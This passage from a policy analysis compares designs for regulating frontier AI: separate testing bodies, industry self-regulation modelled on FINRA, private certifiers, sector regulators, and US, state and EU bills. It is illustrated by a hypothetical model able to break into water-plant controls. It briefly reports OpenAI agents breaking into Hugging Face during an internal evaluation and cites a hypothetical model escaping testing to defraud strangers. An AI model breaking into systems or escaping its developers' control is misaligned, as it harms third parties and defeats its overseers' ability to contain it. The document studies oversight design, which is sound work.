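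Letting the companies pay for tools is sensible, because they have the money and the engineers, but they would then have some say over what gets built. If nobody builds a replica of a water plant's control system, for example, no evaluator can run the test that caught Calder 3. The specification body would therefore need the power to demand a missing test.

The evaluators' income is a harder problem. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit several years of funding and provide access to their models, including internal ones, under one agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. This would stop a company from cancelling the next year's payment in response to a bad result. But if some of that money reached the evaluators, the arrangement would resemble the credit-rating model that Nguyen and colleagues criticise. A levy that the government collected and distributed would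 fit their principles better.

They also leave open who would act on a bad result. The three tasks help establish how dangerous a model is, but none includes the power to take it off the market.

### When the two bodies disagree or wait

Separating assessment from decision is hardest when the assessor and the decision-maker disagree or wait for each other. The assessor may find a danger that the decision-maker ignores, or the decision-maker may want to act on a danger that the assessor has not confirmed. The BSE Inquiry found that the government sometimes waited for advice from outside experts when officials could have decided faster themselves.

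European food law handles disagreement mainly by leaving the decision to the Commission, which must take EFSA's opinion into account but need not follow it. In Britain, ministers must explain why they reject advice, which makes rejecting it politically riskier. The political risk is probably high when the advice concerns something people eat, and lower when it concerns a technical test few voters understand.

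Assessors can disagree with each other too. In 1999 the EU's scientific advisers considered British beef safe to export under new controls, but France's food agency did not, and France kept its ban. The EU's highest court ruled against France in 2001, and France lifted the ban the following year. Under the 2002 regulation, EFSA and a national body that have a serious scientific disagreement must resolve it or publish a joint document setting out the disputed points and the uncertainties in the data. The decision-maker can use the document to see where the assessors differ, but she must still decide which of them to believe.

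The regulation has more inventive remedies for delay. If an assessment has identified possible harm but the science remains uncertain, officials may adopt provisional measures while research continues. The measures must be proportionate and reviewed within a reasonable time. In an emergency, the Commission can suspend sales of a food after consulting the countries concerned. A committee of national representatives must then confirm, change or cancel the suspension within ten working days. If a country asks for emergency action and the Commission does nothing, that country can impose its own temporary measures until the EU acts.

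The design separates assessment from decision in normal times but allows urgent decisions before an assessment is finished. It also provides a second decision-maker in case the main one stalls. Some American proposals have the first feature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* would let the government intervene when an imminent threat outpaces existing standards, and a court would promptly review the intervention.

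The law must also settle what happens to a product while an assessment is pending. Many food ingredients and pesticides need approval before anyone can sell them in the EU, so a late assessment keeps them off the market, which is why companies complain about delay. A proposed US framework criticised by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) takes the opposite approach. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would then depend on CAISI's staffing, and Congress could weaken it by cutting the budget, without amending the law.

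Neither rule is obviously right for AI. Keeping every unassessed model off the market would give a slow assessor great power over the industry, while automatic release would reward companies for overwhelming the assessor. Holding back only models that crossed some danger threshold in early tests might be a reasonable compromise, but an official would have to set the threshold, and the rule would not have held back Calder 3, because Calder's own tests found no serious danger.

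### Calder 3 under separate bodies

Suppose Congress has created an independent Testing Institute with its own budget. The Administrator for AI Safety still writes the rules and can now order temporary corrections, but she does not control the Institute. A small investigation board answers to neither of them. When the Institute publishes a finding of danger, the Administrator has ten days to act or to publish her reasons for not acting.

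The Institute's director hears of the university's result on Monday. She does not need a request from the Administrator or money from the department, so her testers start on Tuesday, as quickly as they did under a single head. She still has to take them off the other developer's model. By Friday they have made 20 attempts on a replica of the water plant controls and succeeded in two.

The university succeeded in seven attempts and the other laboratory in two. Reporters ask which laboratory is wrong, but possibly neither is, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten. The two laboratories publish a joint note agreeing that Calder 3 can break in with the free tool, that it succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts overall, and that the university's researchers had practised with the tool for longer. They leave the Administrator to decide whether the tool counts as "expert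 help", because that is a question about the rule.

She is less sure what to do than if she had seen only the result of seven successes out of 20. Calder asks her to wait for the full six weeks of testing. She could order a temporary filter at once and review it when the tests end. If she is cautious, she may instead use most of her ten days, leaving the model on sale for longer than it might have been under a unified design. But with the functions separated, Calder can no longer complain that the people who tested its model worked for the person who wrote the rule, though her own reading of the rule remains open to challenge.

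Months later, the investigation board asks why Calder's tests missed the attack and why the rule never defined "expert help". The Administrator, who drafted that rule, appears before the board as a witness.

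## The case for an industry body or several existing regulators

The designs discussed so far put a government agency in charge. Some critics would instead let the AI industry fund and partly run its own regulator, with an agency supervising it. Others doubt that frontier AI needs a central regulator and would rely on competing private bodies, or on the agencies that already oversee banks, medicines and water supplies.

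### FINRA and the proposals of 2026

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency. Its members are American brokerage firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. FINRA says it writes rules, examines firms, enforces its own rules and federal securities law, and registers the people who work for brokers. Most brokers must belong to FINRA to do business, so a firm that it expels may have to close. The United States has similar bodies for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing.

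In April 2026 Mark Thomas, who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a version for frontier AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gave a fuller design in July. By then Google had made a similar proposal in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. According to Tech Policy Press, Google's "frontier AI regulatory organization" would set safety standards, review company procedures and oversee audits before release. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026).

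Demis Hassabis published his own plan for an oversight body on 14 July. The leading developers would fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune (2026). Developers would show it new models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. If it found a major risk, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

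Days later, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which the president had not yet seen. Developers had reason to welcome a fixed procedure, because in June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed another model at officials' request before releasing it.

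The plan has not produced a regulator. In September Bessent urged a House committee not to exempt developers from liability and warned that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Those remarks are compatible with an industry body under a strong supervisor, but they don't seem intended to build support for one in Congress. He also told the committee that the administration had spent six months developing an AI framework, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

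The three serious bills in Congress would create a government regulator instead, and the president's accord with six companies relies on auditors the companies hire. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted his proposed body running before the end of the year.

### How Thomas's body would work

Any organisation with a model trained using 10^26 or more arithmetic operations would have to join the industry body. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold, which is ten times the one in ControlAI's licensing plan. Thomas accepts that it measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. The supervisor would update the threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves, and would eventually replace it with a test of capability. Foreign developers would have to follow the body's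 rules but could not vote on them. The supervisor, rather than the industry body, would oversee companies deploying open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Member developers would elect some of the board, but independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for its chief executive. A new independent governor would need majority support from the sitting independents and, separately, from the industry governors, and the supervisor could veto a candidate. This procedure should produce the independent governors Thomas wants, whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry governors block anyone they fear.

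The body's technical staff would draft each rule with help from engineers lent by its members. The rule would take effect only if the board and then the supervisor approved it. Thomas expects that members, left alone, would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The supervisor could therefore ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate.

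A separate group of staff would audit everything developers do, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company. The body could order extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would impose most suspensions and large fines, and could also investigate developers itself.

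Thomas expects most disputes to end in a settlement that corrects the problem. If a developer kept contesting a finding, the case would go to formal adjudication. The developer could appeal the decision to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

A charge on computing providers would pay for all this. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so the charge would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American hardware. The body would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval, and Congress would fix a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of computing spending. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year.

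| Function | Industry body | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Drafts the rules and votes on them | Approves or returns them, can impose its own, and decides which developers must join |
| Inspection | Examines developers and imposes lighter penalties | Can investigate directly, suspend models and impose large fines, and hears appeals |
| Money | Sets the budget and hires the staff | Approves the budget, within limits that Congress sets |

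One board would therefore oversee rule-making, inspection and spending, but it would need the supervisor's consent to adopt a rule or a budget. Thomas would build the supervisor from part of CAISI and leave it in the Commerce Department. He concedes that the department tends to favour industry. But he argues that, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies, only a private board can give the regulator any independence from politics.

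Thomas also concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same pay, funding and speed, though he doubts that it would. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is a partial counterexample. It gets its funding from fees on the banks it supervises and has its own pay scale, although its examiners earn far less than $1 million.

### How power moved to the SEC

Thomas would give the supervisor most of its powers at the start. In the securities industry, the government acquired them over decades. Frazier (2026) recounts this history in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, compared the government's power to a shotgun kept "behind the door". Congress then extended the approach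 to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor.

Self-regulation had gaps. In 1975 Congress required SEC approval or review for more of the private bodies' rules and penalties, and gave the SEC more power to change those rules itself. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

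Frazier thinks the problem is partly constitutional. Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power without supervising it, so courts expect public officials to keep the final say. But every approval and appeal adds some of the delay that supporters of self-regulation hope to avoid. He expects an AI body that could block a release to face the same close control.

The SEC is still taking over work from the private bodies. On 20 November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a trading record that FINRA and the stock exchanges run jointly, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC had concluded that having 29 co-owners made the system hard to administer. It would pay its own costs with money from Congress, so budget authority would move too.

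FINRA asked the SEC on 2 November to let industry governors outnumber public ones on its board by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The public majority dates from a 1996 enforcement case, in which the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq market properly and that dealers had undue influence over it. FINRA argues that the conflict disappeared when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006.

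Thomas treats an independent majority as a main defence against capture, so this request should worry him. Congress could write the majority into an AI statute, so that changing it would require a new law.

An industry body for AI might still work, but it would start roughly where FINRA is after ninety years, with a government agency approving every rule. Its staff might still draft rules faster than civil servants could, but the better argument for an industry body is probably that it could pay its staff properly.

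### Industry money

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with credit ratings is a stronger objection to some of these plans than to others. A bond issuer could take its business to a more generous rating agency, but a developer under Thomas's scheme could not switch, because membership would be compulsory and there would be only one body. Charging computing providers would further weaken the link between the body's funding and the firms it oversees, but would not remove it, because Google sells computing and builds frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and own stakes in developers.

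Hassabis's plan is more vulnerable because the leading developers would fund the body directly. While participation remained voluntary, a developer that disliked its results could leave and might stop funding the body.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that an AI examiner would soon find information that was itself a national security asset, which FINRA's examinations have never produced. No funding rule would remove this difference. Early access to every leading developer's models would make the examiner one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A private body would need government help to protect itself, which is another reason to expect officials to tighten their control.

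### Calder 3 before an industry board

Suppose Calder 3 is large enough to make Calder a member of Thomas's body. If the model were below the size threshold, the body would have no authority over Calder unless the supervisor added the company, which it could do only case by case and only if Calder had plainly arranged itself to avoid the rules. As a member's model, Calder 3 would have gone on sale only after passing both Calder's safety tests and the body's. Those tests evidently did not include the free scanning tool.

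The computing charge funds the examiners, who start work on Tuesday. They are checking a model that their own organisation let through, so they have a reason to hope the university is wrong. The supervisor can send its own investigators if it suspects the examiners are biased.

Calder might accept a temporary filter within days, because a contested case could end with the supervisor suspending the model. If Calder fights, the meaning of "expert help" goes to adjudication and could then reach the board, where some governors owe their seats to Calder's rivals. A rival would benefit from a strict reading if its model cannot attack water plants, but would prefer a lenient one if it can. In the second case, the rival might know about the ability before anyone else. The independent governors could outvote the industry's governors if they understood the test well enough to disagree with them.

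### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball (2025) objects to having a single AI regulator, whoever pays for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* starts from public choice economics, which studies regulation by asking what officials, lobbyists and politicians each stand to gain. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many other organised groups. A central regulator with broad powers would give them all a single body to lobby for slower or less useful AI.

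They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball cites a Nevada bill of this kind. He thinks such conflicts are political, and that legislators should settle them openly instead of passing them to an agency that is supposed to be technical. He worries less about technology companies using regulation to shut out competitors, which he says they have rarely tried to do in recent decades.

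He has practical objections too:

- Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and an AI regulator would need AI to do its job.
- Congress may not fund it. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips uses outdated computer systems, although both parties support the controls.
- Developers may not share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

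The chokepoint argument is strongest against an agency that covers every use of AI. Lawyers would have little reason to lobby a regulator that could consider only biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The argument applies more to ControlAI's plan, because its licences for applications could cover a law firm's software as well as a hospital's. A narrow regulator might acquire broader powers later, but Congress would have to grant most of them, so the lobbying would take place in Congress, where Ball wants it.

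### Competing private regulators

Ball does not think that punishing misuse is enough. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case while the developer had little obligation to prevent the next one. He proposes the following arrangement instead:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies, each with its own safety standards.
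2. A developer chooses one of them, or none.
3. The chosen body certifies the developer and audits it once a year.
4. In return, people whom a user harms with the model cannot sue the developer, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from internal testing and defrauds strangers, so OpenAI would presumably have remained liable for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

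Each private body would control its own standards, audits and budget, which makes it a small unified regulator. The commission could revoke a body's licence but would have no general power to write rules. Ball hopes competition would keep costs down and encourage new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance.

The credit-rating objection applies most strongly here, because developers would choose their own examiners. Ball answers that if the commission closed a negligent body, all its clients would lose their legal protection, so careful developers would avoid a lax one. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use, because closing a popular body would punish many companies that had done nothing wrong. The scheme also needs Congress to protect developers from lawsuits, which is close to what Bessent told lawmakers to refuse.

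In the Calder case, the private body could tell Calder to add a filter or lose its certificate. Calder could decline and keep selling the model, because Ball's plan gives nobody the power to take it off the market. Calder's managers would weigh the cost of the filter against the cost of lawsuits after an attack. A large company with a lot to lose would probably add the filter. A small one that could go bankrupt might take the risk, and the people who drink the water would bear most of that risk.

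### Britain's sector regulators

A government could also leave AI to the regulators it already has. A medicines regulator has inspectors, legal powers and long experience of judging whether a device is safe for patients. A new AI agency would have to learn about medicine, banking and water supply. The danger of a model also depends on its use, which the sector's regulator usually understands best.

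In a white paper of March 2023, Britain's Conservative government declined to create an AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. The Financial Conduct Authority would apply them to banks, for instance, and the medicines regulator to medical devices. The principles had no legal force of their own. A central team in government would watch for risks that no regulator covered. Four regulators with digital responsibilities coordinate through a voluntary forum, which cannot give any of them orders.

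The Labour government that took office in July 2024 broadly kept this arrangement for the uses of AI, but said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it cannot order a developer to change one. Labour's promise of a law suggests ministers saw that the regulators overseeing banks and hospitals have little power over the companies that build the models.

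Frazier proposes an American version that would cover developers. Private evaluation bodies would each specialise in one kind of risk and answer to the agency that already handles it. The cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the biological risk body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models the system covered and set the minimum tests. For each kind of risk, the private body could write standards and run evaluations, but a public agency would make or promptly review any decision to suspend a model.

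Suppose the threatened water plants are in England. The Drinking Water Inspectorate can require water companies to secure their control systems without needing to know what "expert help" means. This could protect the public better than a filter on Calder 3, since other models might find the same weakness. But the Inspectorate could not make Calder add the filter. The AI Security Institute could repeat the university's test and ask Calder to act. If the model turned out the following week to break into hospital equipment, a different regulator would have to start again with different companies.

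### Failures between bodies

Under any of these plans, something could go wrong that each body regards as another's job. In Thomas's design, the board could say the supervisor had approved a bad rule, and the supervisor could say it had relied on the experts who drafted it. Congress could reasonably blame the supervisor, which makes the final decision on every rule and has a duty to oversee the body. The board is harder to hold to account because, although the supervisor could overrule it and penalise the body, only the board could remove its own members.

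Ball's commission would be accountable for the bodies it licensed, and each body would be accountable for the audits it carried out. Only the courts would deal with a developer that had never joined one of these bodies, and usually only after somebody was hurt.

Dividing oversight among sector regulators leaves the most gaps. If Calder 3 could hack into a laboratory that makes DNA to order and work out which sequence to request, Frazier's cybersecurity body would test the first ability and his biological body the second. Each might find a moderate danger, and neither would necessarily test the two abilities together. Under his plan, CAISI could require a combined test and would be clearly responsible if it did not. A British coordinator could point out the gap but could not require a regulator to run the test.

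Congress could make one agency responsible for any AI risk that no other regulator covers. But this would create a small central regulator, because the agency would need staff who could test models for many kinds of danger, money to pay them and the power to give developers orders.

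## How current laws and bills divide authority over AI

No American or European law gives one official control over the rules, inspectors and budget for regulating frontier AI. The table compares three laws with a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
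|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The legislature, though companies write their own safety frameworks | The legislature and an office in the state's financial regulator | EU lawmakers, with guidelines from the Commission |
| Who inspects or tests? | Private verifiers licensed by the Under Secretary | Nobody: the law creates no inspectors | The law creates no testing programme | The AI Office, or experts appointed for the task |
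| Who controls the money? | Fees pay for registration, and the official summary mentions no appropriation | The ordinary state budget process | The financial regulator | The Commission, within the EU budget |
| Who can remove the head? | By default, the Commerce Secretary | The law is silent; the governor appoints the emergency director, and voters elect the attorney general | The law is silent; the governor appoints the head of the financial regulator | The Commission |
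| Who receives incident reports? | The Under Secretary, within 72 hours | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | The office in the financial regulator, within 72 hours | The AI Office, "without undue delay" |
| Who may publish findings? | Developers, with redactions; the Under Secretary reports yearly totals | Developers; the emergency office issues an anonymised yearly summary | Developers; the office issues a yearly report | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |

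### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Under Secretary most of the authority over policy. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would issue minimum requirements for the frameworks in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

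The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could also raise that threshold, so that the law covers fewer companies, but could not lower it. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a developer may build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and only Congress could then bring it under the law. The ban on lowering the threshold looks like a mistake, because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set it where it captures the models that present catastrophic risk.

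Private verifiers would do most of the inspecting. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would see unredacted records, question staff, and report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment of the largest developers at any time, but a verifier would carry it out.

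Nguyen and colleagues' objection about credit ratings applies here, since the company picks its examiner. The bill offers some protection. A verifier must show that it is independent of the industry and can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. But a licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. With only two or three verifiers in business, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to close one.

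The bill would provide little funding. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register they must appear on. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no appropriation for licensing verifiers or reading incident reports. It also mentions no protection against dismissal for the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. In American law, whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss that official too. This is a practical concern, given that Burns lasted four days at CAISI.

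Enforcement would again be separate from rulemaking. The Under Secretary could write a rule and learn that a developer had broken it, but only the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue the developer for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### Who could stop a model

Only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model. The Secretary would first have to consult the Under Secretary, the official with the most technical knowledge, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

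Congress can at least summon and blame a cabinet secretary, which is a fair reason to put such a drastic power at that level. The Secretary could issue a 45-day order on a preliminary finding. A final order would need written reasons and would last 90 days, renewable only with a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

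One provision requires the department to apply the Secretary's published methods for measuring the risk in question before making the finding, but only if the Secretary has published any. This may give the department a reason not to publish methods, although a court might be less willing to uphold an order made without them.

Suppose Calder is large enough to need a verifier. Calder would not have to file an incident report about the university's discovery, because the July bill's list of critical safety incidents does not include worrying test results. The list does include some events that have hurt nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report after deciding that its earlier assessment no longer held. Calder would then have 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response, along with the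 verifier's opinion of it. By this route, four weeks could pass before the Under Secretary knew what Calder intended to do.

An emergency order would be quicker, but Calder's lawyers would have a new argument against it. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model "materially" contributed, so they would point to the scanning tool again. This argument looks weaker than the one about "expert help", because the tool presumably cannot break into a water plant by itself. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on the day a six-week test began, it would expire three days after the test ended.

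### The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, which mainly changes how the bill would affect state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The revision would displace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally joined the new one, though Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

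Two rival proposals appeared in early December. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the SAFE AI Act's draft text on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

| Bill | Who tests models | How the government can block one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verifiers | It can block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards |
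| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | A developer needs approval before any release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the supervision that Wills recommends. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including company staff, used them. The government would also set the safety standards, so an evaluator who found a gap in one could tell the people able to fix it without going through a private firm that wanted to keep its client. CAISI could make companies state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development.

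This would give one office a lot of discretion, which the sponsors have tried to limit. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises developers "due process" and describes the emergency power as targeted, for use in serious and immediate danger. Representative Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and room for states such as Utah to add safeguards.

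Timing is a more immediate weakness. The Secretary could halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, the Secretary would have to decide whether to halt a model without most of the inspection system meant to inform that decision. Congress could shorten the gap by having evaluators start earlier and leaving the standards until later, since evaluators can learn a good deal about a model before anyone has agreed on what it must do to pass.

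MONITOR separates testing from approval, much as European food law does. But its verifiers would examine models that developers want to sell and could not release without approval. A slow verifier would cost its client money every day, so developers would have a reason to prefer quick ones. The approving official would have to notice if a quick verifier was careless.

### A second department with a stop button

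The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would report incidents to the department within 15 days, and it could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

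The bill would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties, but OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model in an internal evaluation. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law in its first months on sale.

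This bill and the July FRONTIER Act would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an order from the Commerce Secretary would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would give Homeland Security the same power. If one department ordered a developer to act and the other reassured it, the developer would probably ask a court which to follow. The exclusive clause is useful because it would prevent such disputes, whichever department Congress chooses.

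Deadlines would differ too. A company that suffered a serious incident might have to report it to Commerce within three days and to Homeland Security within 15, and the two reports might have to contain different information. Sending a single form to both departments would take little effort, and neither would then have to rely on the other to learn of an incident.

### Frameworks and the calendar in Congress

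Some proposals in Congress are not yet bills. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic AI risks, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as comprehensive. She would normally become chair when Democrats take control in January, and the committee would have jurisdiction over a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Her preferences may therefore matter more than the exact wording of other members' bills.

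Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework is unusually clear about funding. A National AI Charter Authority would license companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing, and charter fees would pay for it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This is a nearly unified design, but only for companies worth less than $1 billion. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and vote on it again every ten years. Every leading developer is worth far more than that threshold.

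Senator Sanders plans to bring back his bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Congressional committees have an interest in how a regulator is designed because they would oversee it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the 269-page draft behind the FRONTIER Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into separate bills to avoid that. The FRONTIER Act still went to two committees, Science and Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). An Under Secretary who answered to both might get conflicting instructions, or each committee might leave the hard questions to the other.

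Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package in December. This Congress ends in early January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### California and New York

States have acted first, mostly by requiring companies to publish their own safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut requires only internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

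In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The office has 24-hour staff and can warn counties, but it has no laboratory for frontier models. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, for up to $1 million per violation. Neither office has the job of inspecting the developer to find out what happened.

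New York first planned to send AI incident reports to its attorney general and its homeland security division. The amended law sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, while the attorney general keeps the power to sue. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its managers have experience overseeing complex firms over many years. But the AI law relies on documents that developers file, which a bank examiner would consider a poor substitute for inspecting the model on site.

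Calder might not have to report the university's finding to either state, because Calder 3 has not harmed anybody yet. California also requires large developers to send the emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these would not help much because Calder's own tests missed the attack.

California may go further. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and state emergency response. The July FRONTIER Act would have prevented the state from imposing some of these duties, but Trahan's revision would probably allow them if they were stricter than the federal ones. A developer would then have to satisfy two regulators, and California would have a reason to build the inspectorate it currently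 lacks.

### Europe's two routes for incident reports

Only the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model, including by examining its source code. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

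The Commission both assesses the risks of frontier AI and makes the decisions, whereas in food EFSA assesses the risks. The Commission also promotes European AI, and its AI Office has staff working on innovation. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, which slightly separates assessment from decision-making. But the panel lacks EFSA's staff and cannot publish a verdict with nearly the standing of an EFSA opinion.

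National authorities oversee most other uses of AI, so a single failure can produce two reports. For example, if a French water company buys a control system built on Calder 3 and the system cuts off a city's supply, the seller must tell the French authority, within two days when the disruption is serious and irreversible. Calder, as the provider of the model, must report to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities "as appropriate". The French authority knows the water plant but may be unable to examine the model. It can ask the AI Office for help, and the office has up to 30 days to send the information it considers relevant.

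The split makes sense when there is no incident, because a French inspector is better placed to visit a French water plant. But 30 days is far too long during an incident. The law could require the two authorities to exchange reports on the day they receive them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, which include this one. In practice, that would also delay the accompanying reports. The Commission also proposed that the AI Office supervise more of the systems that companies build on their own models. This change would remove one of the two routes when the same company makes the model and the product, but it would not help in the French example, where different companies make them.

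Each of the EU's 27 member states must name at least one authority to supervise the market and one to approve the private bodies that certify products, although one agency may fill both roles. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline. Ireland announced 15 authorities in September 2025, most of them existing sector regulators, while Spain had created a dedicated AI agency.

### Poland's regulator

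Poland's planned AI regulator kept its name but lost much of its independence. The digital affairs ministry's first draft law, in October 2024, proposed an independent Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. It would supervise the market under the EU law and include members from existing regulators, such as those for competition and finance. The commission instead became an authority whose staff and budget sit in a ministry.

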